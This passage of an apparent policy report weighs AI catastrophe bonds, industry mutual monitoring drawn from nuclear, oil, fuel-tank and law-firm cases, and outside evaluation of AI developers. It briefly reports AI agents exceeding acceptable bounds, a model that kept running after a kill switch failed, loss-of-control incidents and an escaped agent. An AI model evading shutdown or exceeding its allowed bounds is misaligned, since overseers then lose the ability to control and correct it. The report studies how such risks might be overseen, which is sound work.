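Ordinary catastrophe bonds appeal to investors partly because hurricanes have little effect on the stock market. An AI catastrophe would lower AI share prices, so an AI bond would probably lose money on the same day as an investor's technology shares. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could offset this by betting against those shares. That would cost them money in ordinary years, so they might want a higher coupon.

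The contract must also define a catastrophe. A bond that pays when a court awards damages follows the developer's actual liability, but victims might wait years. A bond that pays when an AI system does something measurable, such as gaining control of more than a stated amount of resources, would pay sooner but might pay for a harmless event or fail to pay for a harmful one. Reti and Weil suggest combining the two, so that the measurable event moves the money into escrow and a court's decision releases it.

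A third option is to pay when AI losses across the whole industry exceed a set amount. This would suit a mutual, which has to pay no matter which member is at fault, but it would weaken each developer's incentive to be careful. Reti and Weil would counter this by adding a surcharge to each developer's coupon, based on an independent index of its safety practices.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that bonds are unlikely to provide much of the cover. Bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cover in the cyber market, and they are expensive because investors must put up the full amount in advance. Investors also know far less about frontier models than the developers do, so a bond would need the same costly risk assessment as an insurance policy.

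Even at Reti and Weil's upper figure, the bonds and the members' assessments together would cover only about a quarter of a $50 billion loss. Federal reinsurance would have to pay the rest, or the victims would bear it.

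## Whether mutual monitoring has made industries safer

A pool too small to pay for a catastrophe could still be worth having if it made one less likely. In mutual monitoring, companies check one another's safety, or set up a body to do it, because they all share the cost of accidents. US nuclear utilities have monitored one another since 1979, and their reactors have become much more reliable. But regulation, ownership and electricity pricing changed over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much monitoring contributed.

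### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Congress had begun to make them liable for one another's accidents in 1975, but Trout notes that this liability did not lead them to create an effective body to police themselves. They created one only after Three Mile Island showed that one company's mistake could turn the public and the government against every plant. Walter McCarthy, head of Detroit Edison, told other chief executives that each of them was "a hostage of every other licensee".

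His remark gave the standard history of INPO its title, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Its author, Rees, drew on more than a hundred interviews and described safety practices before the accident as appalling.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes staff on loan from other utilities, so some of the reviewers have run a control room themselves. They assess how well employees know and do their jobs, the condition of equipment, the quality of procedures and the effectiveness of management (Taylor and Wolak, 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*). INPO made more than 1,200 of these visits between 1980 and 2010. It also runs a training academy, studies significant incidents and shares the lessons with other plants.

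After visiting a plant, INPO briefs the company's chief executive in person, with the plant's managers present. It grades each plant from one, the best, to five, and once a year its president shows all the grades to the assembled chief executives. One of them, who called the method "management by embarrassment", told Rees that this was the only time he learned how his peers ranked. Companies with ones received praise and a plaque, while those with fours and fives had to listen to a frank discussion of their problems.

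The worst grade also raises the plant's premium at Nuclear Electric.

At first, INPO sent its reports to the whole industry, hoping to shame the worst performers. Rees read dozens of them and found that they avoided blunt language because the chief executives who controlled INPO were nervous about putting criticism in writing. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, a later head of INPO, said this led to more candid discussions.

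The same secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge INPO's work, and companies that share a reputation have reasons to hide faults as well as fix them. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both began to come out. Trout reports that the two companies abruptly settled under pressure from other plant owners.

INPO's founders considered appointing directors from outside the industry. They decided that utilities would be less likely to accept such a board, so they chose chief executives of companies that own plants. INPO therefore has excellent access to the people it criticises, but it also answers to them.

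### Peach Bottom

Embarrassment does not seem to have been enough to make the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania improve. In December 1984 an INPO evaluation found "clear evidence of declining performance" and called the problems longstanding, according to the *Peach Bottom Chronology* compiled by TMIA, a local campaign group. An NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls in 1985. That December INPO concluded that the plant was still getting worse.

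INPO blamed the owner, Philadelphia Electric, for failing to enforce standards and for long-standing habits that prevented change. Its president, Zack Pate, wrote the chief executive a stern letter and met him privately. A later evaluation still found many problems.

On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant's two working reactors to shut down because of operator misconduct, including sleeping on duty. Pate then called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", according to TMIA. The NRC's order came 27 months after INPO's December 1984 finding.

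INPO also formed a panel of industry figures, which harshly criticised the company's senior management. According to Trout, who relies on Rees, INPO took the exceptional step of sharing its unheeded warnings with the company's board and the NRC. The board pushed the top executives into early retirement in 1988, while the reactors were still shut. Their successors carried out INPO's reforms, and safety and reliability improved.

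Taylor and Wolak present these events as an example of INPO's power to enforce its recommendations, but they don't mention the NRC's order, which changes the lesson considerably. For more than two years, Philadelphia Electric could fall short of its peers' expectations and keep selling electricity. The executives lost their jobs only after the NRC's order had stopped the plant from earning money. INPO still made an important contribution, because it could tell the board in detail that management was the problem, and the board was more likely to believe this from other utilities.

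### How much reactors improved

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Average capacity factor (output as a share of what reactors could produce at full power all year) | From under 50% in the early 1970s to almost 91% in 2010 |
| Risk of an unplanned outage | Fell faster after Three Mile Island than before |
| INPO's index of plant performance | Almost doubled from 1995 to 2004 |
| Modelled accident risk at a range of representative plants | Fell to between a third and a seventh of its earlier level |

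Taylor and Wolak report the first three measures. The last comes from NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*. NEI is the industry's lobby group, but it says the estimates come from the NRC's own risk models and data.

None of these measures counts severe accidents, which are too rare to show a trend. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the Washington watchdog group POGO, quotes a warning that the NRC itself saw about a 50-50 chance of another severe accident within twenty years. No US reactor has had one in the thirty years since. But if the risk had stayed at that level, there would still have been about a 35 percent chance of thirty years without a severe accident, so the record doesn't rule out the estimate.

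Unplanned outages are common enough to study. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996), cited by Taylor and Wolak, analysed how long reactors ran before an unexpected shutdown. The risk of a shutdown fell most at the plants that had been least reliable before Three Mile Island. This would be expected if INPO made the worst plants catch up. But some of those plants may just have had bad luck earlier, in which case they would have improved without any help.

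INPO's index mixes safety with commercial success. It includes automatic shutdowns, which matter for safety, but also the capacity factor, which is the share of its maximum possible output that a plant actually produces. A company that found a quicker way to refuel its reactor would score better even if the reactor were no safer.

### Profit, ownership and regulation

Utilities had strong financial reasons to make their reactors more reliable. Around 2011, wholesale electricity sold for an average of $50 to $60 per megawatt-hour in most US markets, while a reactor cost only about $15 per megawatt-hour to run. At $50, a reactor of 1,000 megawatts would earn the difference of $35 on every megawatt-hour:

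- one day at full power: 24,000 megawatt-hours × $35 = $840,000
- a year at a capacity factor of 91 percent instead of 50 percent: about 3.6 million extra megawatt-hours × $35 = about $126 million

An insurer's surcharge is small compared with a reactor's earnings. Doubling the premium on South Texas's primary policy for 2014 would have cost the plant $4.8 million, or less than six days of one such reactor's earnings. Nuclear Electric's power to withdraw cover was presumably a much stronger incentive.

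Before the late 1980s, many utilities earned little extra by running their reactors more, because state regulators set prices to recover costs. In 1988, California fixed a generous price for each unit of electricity from the Diablo Canyon plant, so its owner earned more by keeping the reactors running. Other states adopted similar schemes, and many plants later began selling into competitive markets. Studies link both changes to better performance. Taylor and Wolak also describe capacity factors as rising steadily from the early 1970s, so some of the improvement began before INPO existed.

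Ownership also became more concentrated. The number of companies operating US nuclear plants fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by about 2012, and by then ten utilities owned more than 70 percent of the capacity. A company with many reactors can apply what it learns at one to the others. France, with standard designs and a single owner for many plants, achieved high operating efficiency much earlier than the United States.

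The NRC also became more demanding. After a reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost its supply of cooling water in 1985, the NRC introduced regular plant reviews by its senior managers and a watch list of plants that performed badly. POGO, which took a much less favourable view of the agency, quoted an NRC chief who complained in 1987 that the agency had given in to pressure and "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself".

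The work of INPO and the NRC overlaps, which makes it hard to divide credit for any safety improvements between them. Commentators say that the NRC often adopts INPO's standards as its own. The two bodies also jointly prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (NRC, 2026), the country's latest report under the international nuclear safety convention. Every US nuclear utility belongs to INPO and the NRC regulates every plant, so there are no similar American plants without INPO or the NRC to use as a comparison.

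INPO probably helped make nuclear plants safer. It found Peach Bottom's problems years before the shutdown, and it gave plants a way to learn from one another's mistakes that the profit motive alone would not have provided. But the figures don't show how large its effect was, and crediting mutual monitoring with the whole improvement would seriously exaggerate its role.

Profit can also discourage caution. During the summer of 2011, electricity prices in Texas reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns almost $3 million an hour. An owner with doubts about a valve would have a strong reason to wait for the price to fall before shutting down the reactor to inspect the valve.

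### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, seventeen years after Davis-Besse's loss of cooling water, workers at the plant found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining held back the high-pressure water inside. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water and operators would have had to rely on emergency systems.

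The acid had been corroding the lid for years. Rust and boric acid had repeatedly clogged filters inside the containment, and a photograph taken during the refuelling outage in 2000 showed rust-coloured deposits on the lid. In 2001 the NRC wanted plants at risk of cracked nozzles to inspect the nozzles by the end of the year. The owner, FirstEnergy, asked for more time, and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February 2002. The plant then stayed shut for about two years.

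INPO, Nuclear Electric and the liability insurer ANI all monitored plants like this one. INPO's and the insurers' findings are largely confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell what their inspectors had noticed or whether they had warned FirstEnergy. Their monitoring did not get the company to clean the lid properly or shut down the reactor in time. The accident is therefore evidence against every part of the system, including the regulator that had succeeded at Peach Bottom.

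Nuclear Electric did examine the damage closely after FirstEnergy filed an insurance claim. In a report for the arbitration, FirstEnergy's consultants argued that much of the damage had happened quickly. The company's own earlier investigation had found that the corrosion took years, and in 2007 the NRC demanded an explanation. The speed presumably mattered because Nuclear Electric's policies cover sudden damage and exclude ordinary corrosion. An insurer can investigate the cause of an accident thoroughly when contesting a claim, even if it missed that cause when it could still have acted on it.

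The case also shows a limit to having several inspectors. If they all rely on the company's records and believe that its managers are competent, they are likely to miss the same problems.

### What insurers' ratings can show

When ANI's engineers visit a plant to rate it for its premium, they also recommend improvements. ANI's *Engineering for Safety* describes these visits as a supplement to inspections by the NRC and INPO.

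Trout cites the correlation between ANI's ratings, the NRC's reports and INPO's index from *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (Gudgel, 2022), a dissertation that compares nuclear power, pollution and cybersecurity in health care. Gudgel concluded more broadly that insurance can make companies that use emerging technologies safer. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel, 2023), an article, also relates premiums for liability and property insurance to measures of nuclear safety.

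The correlation shows that ANI's engineers can tell good plants from bad ones, but not that the ratings prevented any accidents. If every plant manager ignored ANI, well-run plants would still get good ratings from ANI, good reports from the NRC and good scores from INPO, so the three would still agree. Safer plants would also still pay lower premiums, even though ANI had only measured their safety.

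Even an improvement after a surcharge would be weak evidence that the surcharge worked. Suppose a group of plants each average four unplanned shutdowns a year, but the number varies by chance, and ANI raises the premium of any plant that has eight. The next year, those plants will again average about four, so the surcharge will appear to have halved their shutdowns although it had no effect.

A better test would compare how much plants improved after narrowly avoiding a surcharge with how much others improved after barely incurring one. The country has only a few dozen sites, so the comparison might not produce a clear answer.

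### Underground fuel tanks

Petrol stations provided a much better test of whether insurance prevents accidents, because one state changed its system while its neighbours did not. Federal rules require owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they can pay to clean up a leak. Many states set up public funds to help owners meet this requirement, and the funds usually charged about the same for rusting tanks as for new ones.

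Michigan's fund ran out of money in 1995, so owners had to turn to private insurers, which charged more for tanks that were more likely to leak. This gave owners a reason to replace or close old tanks. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used 14 years of records on individual sites to compare Michigan with states that kept their funds. It estimated that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20 percent, which meant over 3,000 fewer leaks in eight years and savings of more than $400 million in clean-up costs and environmental harm.

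This is stronger evidence of prevention than anything from the nuclear industry, although it concerns pricing by commercial insurers rather than monitoring by fellow members. The study compares private insurance with a public fund that hardly distinguished between owners, so it doesn't show that tanks leaked less than they would have if uninsured owners had paid for every leak themselves.

The result is still a reason for caution about how an AI pool divides its costs, because a scheme that charged every developer the same amount, or charged by size alone, would resemble the public funds more than the private insurers. An AI mutual would also start with almost no loss record, while the private insurers could learn from thousands of past leaks.

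### Large law firms

The law firm mutuals that Friedman points to are a closer parallel to a mutual of AI developers because they cover claims by third parties. *Mutually Assured Protection among Large U.S. Law Firms* (Baker and Swedloff, 2017) used interviews and documents to study why nearly half of the largest US firms belong to such mutuals when they could buy commercial insurance with fewer obligations.

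Member firms contribute capital and their partners' time, and disclose information about their finances, management, strategic plans and malpractice claims. The mutuals employ lawyers who specialise in preventing claims and advise the firms on matters such as conflicts of interest. For example, the lawyers might urge a firm to require a colleague's approval before a partner accepts a client.

Baker and Swedloff's evidence suggests that members value this help and take it seriously. It can't show how many malpractice claims the mutuals prevented, because firms choose whether to join, and those willing to open their books may have been more careful from the start. Malpractice risks are also quite different from those of frontier AI, since claims are frequent enough for a mutual to learn from and rarely threaten the whole profession.

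### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry tried self-regulation without an insurer. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. In its early years, the programme required no independent inspections and set no explicit penalty for breaking the codes.

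*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies, using emissions data from about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in the same type of business were more likely to join. Members then reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without reducing their pollution.

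However, a later paper, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), estimated that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by well over half. Both this estimate and the earlier finding may be right. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and can kill its employees, so managers have reason to use good advice on preventing one. Most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people, so managers have less reason to act unless somebody makes them.

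A catastrophe caused by an AI developer could resemble industrial emissions, which mostly harm outsiders, more than an explosion, which also damages the company's own plant. Shared advice might then be enough to prevent accidents that damage the developer's own systems, but protecting outsiders would require enforcement.

### What the successful schemes have in common

In the more successful schemes, inspectors could observe the things that affected risk. An INPO team can watch operators during a shift, and an insurer can find out whether a fuel tank has a leak detector. Law firms' mutuals can ask to see the procedure for accepting clients. But access alone is not enough. At Davis-Besse the deposits were visible, but someone had to look at the lid and understand what they meant.

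These schemes also had penalties that members could not easily ignore. A Michigan station owner whose tank no insurer would cover had to find another way to prove that he could pay for a leak, or close the tank. A nuclear company without property insurance would violate NRC rules. Philadelphia Electric's executives tolerated INPO's disapproval for years but could not keep their jobs without their board's support. Responsible Care had no comparable penalty, and its members' record on emissions was poor as a result.

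Finally, a public authority backed most of these penalties. The NRC shut down Peach Bottom, and federal rules made tank owners prove they could pay. Law firms are a partial exception. No agency routinely inspects them, but courts make them pay for malpractice and can discipline individual lawyers. Trout attributes INPO's success partly to the constant threat of stricter regulation, along with peer pressure and the industry's dependence on fragile public trust.

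That threat works only if companies believe it. Taylor and Wolak argue that nuclear utilities feared for their whole industry because the country could generate electricity in other ways. Banks had less to fear before the 2008 financial crisis, because governments considered finance essential and were likely to rescue it. Regulated electricity prices also limited what a utility could gain from taking risks, while banks faced no similar limit.

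Frontier AI could resemble either industry. A public backlash after a disaster might threaten every developer, giving them the same reason to monitor one another that utilities had in 1979. But Trout observes that US administrations of both parties increasingly treat AI as critical to national security and the economy. Developers that expected the government to protect them after an accident would have less reason to worry about a careless rival and more to gain from keeping up with it.

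## Whether competing AI developers could inspect one another

In 1980 most US electric utilities were regulated monopolies, each with its own territory, so a utility lost no customers if a visiting engineer from another utility learned a better way to run a reactor. Frontier AI developers sell similar products to the same businesses and guard their training methods. An engineer who inspected a rival could learn methods worth billions of dollars.

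Suppose membership in a mutual is worth $40 million a year to a developer, but inspections by rivals' engineers carry a 2 percent annual chance of leaking a method worth $5 billion. The expected cost of a leak is $100 million a year, so the developer stays out. If the inspectors worked for an organization that couldn't use the method, and the chance of a leak fell to 0.5 percent, the expected cost would be $25 million a year and the developer would join.

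Competitors sometimes disclose internal information to a shared mutual insurer. Large law firms show their mutuals their strategic plans, and shipowners who compete for cargo share the cost of claims through their clubs. But a rival could copy little of value from a ship's hull or a law firm's procedure for accepting clients. Offshore oil is a closer comparison to AI, because oil companies compete for drilling rights and protect their technology.

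### The oil industry after Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 a BP well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed eleven workers and started the largest marine oil spill in US history. In January 2011 a presidential commission on the spill recommended that the industry create its own safety institute, which would set standards and enforce them alongside the government. The commission's main model was INPO, the nuclear utilities' joint safety body.

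The commission knew that the comparison was imperfect, because offshore operations varied more than nuclear plants and oil companies had more reason to worry about trade secrets and antitrust law. It still titled its chapter on the subject "Safety is not proprietary". The commission also advised against putting the institute inside the American Petroleum Institute, because that body lobbied for the industry and had opposed stricter safety rules.

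The American Petroleum Institute set up the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 and kept it as part of the institute. The centre accredits outside firms that audit how companies manage safety. It also collects incident data from its members and publishes the totals. Unlike the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), it does not send rivals' engineers to grade each operator and then show the grades to a meeting of chief executives. Federal rules require the audits, so operators would need them even without the centre.

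Oil companies cooperated more readily on emergency equipment. Within months of the explosion, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell announced a joint company that would keep equipment ready to cap a runaway deepwater well. Companies can share a capping device without revealing where they plan to drill. AI developers might likewise find it easier to share tools for shutting down an escaped agent than to show one another how they trained it.

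No offshore spill in US waters since 2010 has been nearly as large as that one. This is little evidence of the centre's effect, since spills of that size were rare before it existed and the government also tightened its rules on wells. The industry's choice of institution is more informative, because even after a disaster, and with a detailed proposal for something like INPO, competing oil companies settled for outside auditors and pooled statistics.

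### What an inspector would need to see

| To check | The inspector would need | A rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | Unreleased models, with safeguards off, and their written reasoning | What the next product can do, and text on which to train its own model |
| Security | Known weaknesses, and who can reach the model's parameters | How somebody could steal the model |
| Training incidents | Records of training runs in which a model misbehaved | Training methods |
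| Internal use | What AI agents do inside the company, and what staff say about them | Research priorities and pace |

An inspector who saw only finished models would miss much that an insurer would want to know. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that on September 20, 2026, an automated kill switch failed and a model kept running for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. Such a failure might leave no trace in the model that the developer eventually sold.

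The same law firm cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had exceeded acceptable bounds. A developer could probably show a rival a summary of those incidents safely. But to check the summary, someone would have to read a sample of the underlying records, which contain the developer's training methods.

### Rivals' engineers

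People who build frontier models know best where a competitor might have cut corners. OpenAI and Anthropic tried a limited form of mutual inspection in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results in August. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, but that the reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Claude models or better. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy.

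Rivals can therefore criticise each other in public, and even concede a point, without ending their cooperation. But each company tested only models the other had already released, with some safeguards relaxed, and neither looked at the other's training records or internal use of its models. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began in an internal OpenAI test, and this kind of exercise would not have revealed that the test environment was unsafe.

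That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken terms that restrict the use of Claude to build competing products. It promised to keep access open for safety tests. The companies could separate safety testing from competitive use fairly easily because only access to a public model was involved. This would be much harder in an inspection, because an engineer who had spent a week reading a competitor's training logs would remember what was in them.

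After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of development in September 2026, Elon Musk proposed that competing labs test one another's models before release. Fladgate reports the proposal without details. Testing before release would catch more than the 2025 exercise could, but rivals would learn what was coming and when. They would also have a motive to exaggerate faults, because delaying a competitor by a month could be worth a lot of money. Two developers might also agree to go easy on each other. Nuclear utilities faced that temptation too, but they had no similar motive to exaggerate faults, because a utility in Georgia gained nothing from delaying a reactor in Ohio.

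Ownership ties also complicate inspectors' motives. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* notes that Microsoft owns about 27 percent of OpenAI and Amazon has a valuable stake in Anthropic. An inspector on loan from Microsoft would have reasons to be lenient with OpenAI and strict with Anthropic.

A mutual could use rival developers' knowledge to test a model without giving them access to it. Each member could write tests that it thought the others' models might fail, and someone else could run them. The members who wrote the tests would learn only whether a model had passed.

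### The mutual's own staff

Nuclear Electric inspects its members using its own or hired engineers, and an AI mutual could do the same. Its staff would see every member's practices and could compare them, which no single developer can do. Fifty engineers at $1 million a year each would cost five members $10 million a year apiece if they split the bill equally, so money would not be the main obstacle.

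Secrets could still leak through the mutual's board, where members' executives would sit, or when an inspector took a job with a member. The mutual could show the board only grades and proposed penalties, and ban inspectors from working for any member for a year or two after they left. This ban would make recruitment harder, because the best candidates would mostly come from the developers and might want to return.

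These inspectors would be most likely to miss a danger that all the members preferred to ignore, since the members would set their budget. But they would have a great advantage over guest inspectors, because a policy could make access to records and employees a condition of cover, and the mutual would not have to negotiate each visit.

### Outside evaluators

Four competing developers have already let the same outside evaluator examine their models. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, ran a pilot in early 2026 to assess the danger from AI agents that developers use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed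 in its public report, but they had no editorial control.

This assessment is the best evidence that an AI mutual could inspect its members, because four rivals let one organisation examine sensitive material without showing it to one another. It was also easy to agree to, because participation was voluntary, the assessment covered a single month, and a poor result raised nobody's premium.

METR has criticised a company that gives it access. In May 2026, it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and said it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Among other things, the reviewers thought a survey of how people used the model was too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic gave METR more access five months later, so the criticism evidently did not end the relationship.

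That wider access followed Amodei's essay, in which he committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match him. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. An evaluator can see that material and publish a conclusion. A month later, OpenAI announced its own programme with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

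| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No internal Slack; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with staff it has not approved |
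| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. METR has the highest of three levels of access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the section of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, has the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A mutual would need every member to grant something like METR's terms.

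OpenAI's programme is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes work under "scoped rules of access", with a right to tell the public about the limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Altman had promised "employee-like access". Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of that promise.

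The restrictions on talking to staff could matter most. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so, which is a real safeguard, although readers would still not know what the employee had said.

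OpenAI had also fired three safety employees, who then said they feared the company was retreating from embedded evaluation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside investigations of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

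Lawsuits give developers another reason to control what goes into writing. California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced its assessors, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An assessor's frank report could help the state's lawyers. A mutual's inspection reports could also help plaintiffs, and the mutual would have to pay if the lawsuit succeeded and the policy covered it.

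Evaluators can be attacked too, and one that works for several developers is a more attractive target. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole a key for accessing public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Each developer currently chooses its own reviewers and can decline to renew them. Mowshowitz mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire became an assessor. A mutual could improve on current practice by hiring the evaluators and assigning them to members, so that a developer could not replace one that had written a harsh report. The members together might still favour lenient evaluators, but each would have some interest in its rivals getting a strict one.

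### The planned standards body and the White House accord

OpenAI said on September 15, 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to launch the body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had first wanted federal involvement, but a draft executive order stalled within the Trump administration.

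*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the body's tentative name and reports that the companies modeled it on FINRA, which regulates US brokers. The body would resemble FINRA only loosely, because it would have no supervisor and membership would be voluntary. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA, and the law requires most brokers to join it. The enforcement powers of the developers' body remain undecided.

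Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a safety body that would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, and certify auditors, according to 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's article. The working group had not agreed whether the body should test models itself. Even if it didn't, a mutual could adopt its standards and insure only developers that met them, much as Nuclear Electric relies on INPO. By early December the companies had apparently not launched the body.

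The White House accord has moved faster. Six companies signed this voluntary agreement in September, promising internal safety controls and outside auditors. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, their representatives met administration officials on December 3 and agreed to hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls by December 31, 2026. They also agreed to have minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and would aim for an independent committee of each board to review compliance by then.

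If the companies keep to these dates, a mutual could start from audits that already exist. But none of the commitments involves showing an audit to the other signatories, and a company that missed a date would face no legal penalty.

Ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a similar declaration in November, the Paris call for AI safety and security. They agreed to some independent testing and to early warnings. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta had not signed and that nobody had explained how to enforce it. Developers have become much more willing to promise outside inspection since the summer's accidents, but each still decides how much to show and to whom.

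### Antitrust law and jointly owned insurers

Competitors that own an insurer together have to agree on premiums and conditions, which would normally expose them to an antitrust case. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 largely exempts "the business of insurance" where state law regulates it. AI developers could therefore probably set premiums together through a state-supervised mutual, although they could not set the prices of their chatbots together. A mutual that operated only from Bermuda would have a weaker claim to the exemption.

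The antitrust exemption for insurance may not protect inspections by competitors. In *Union Labor Life Insurance v. Pireno* (1982), an insurer had asked a committee of chiropractors to judge whether other chiropractors' treatments and fees were reasonable. The Supreme Court ruled that this peer review was not the business of insurance, because it did not spread risk and the committee's members came from outside the insurance industry. A panel of AI engineers that judged a rival's safety tests would look similar. Without the exemption, the panel would have to comply with ordinary antitrust law, which would not necessarily prohibit it.

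The exemption also does not cover boycotts, coercion or intimidation. The Supreme Court read "boycott" fairly narrowly in *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993). Insurers that jointly refuse to sell except on certain terms are not engaged in a boycott unless they also refuse unrelated business to force those terms on someone. On that reading, an AI mutual could decline to insure a developer that failed its tests, but members with cloud businesses would risk a lawsuit if they also agreed to deny that developer computing power until it gave in.

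Developers could form a risk retention group, a type of insurer that Congress created for companies short of liability insurance. Under the Liability Risk Retention Act of 1986, businesses with similar liability risks can own such a group, which can operate in every state once one state licenses it. The group may cover members' liability to third parties but not their own property, so it suits an AI pool better than a power company. The act also forbids a group to exclude a business solely to give its members a competitive advantage over that business. The word "solely" weakens this protection, because a group could nearly always cite a safety reason as well.

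The same issues have come up in Europe with the shipowners' clubs. The European Commission accepted the clubs' claims-sharing agreement in 1999 because no club could have offered such high cover on its own. But it first made the clubs cut the minimum cover that all of them had to offer from about $18 billion to $4.25 billion, and narrow a rule that discouraged one club from undercutting another to win a shipowner. The Commission opened a new investigation in 2010, partly out of concern that the system might shut out other insurers, and closed it in 2012 without taking action.

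AI developers could make the clubs' main argument fairly persuasively, since none of them can buy anything close to $2 billion of cover for catastrophic risk. The argument would justify sharing losses and probably inspecting members, but it would do little to justify a rule on when members may release new models.

### The dispute over a waiver

That difference helps explain a disagreement in 2026. Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the three companies did not need one to work together, according to Business Today. Lawyers have warned that courts could treat coordination among the leading labs as an agreement to restrict output, Infocom reports.

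Both companies may be right about different kinds of cooperation. An agreement to improve models more slowly, which Amodei also wants, looks a lot like restricting output, but hiring the same evaluator does not, as long as each developer decides for itself what to release. A mutual lies between the two, because refusing to insure a developer could delay its next model if the law required insurance.

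AI Central reports that the government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by the summer of 2026. One think tank suggested a safe harbour for joint research by companies with no more than 25 percent of the market, but that would be unlikely to help Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which together dominate the market. Developers could instead describe a proposed mutual to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan.

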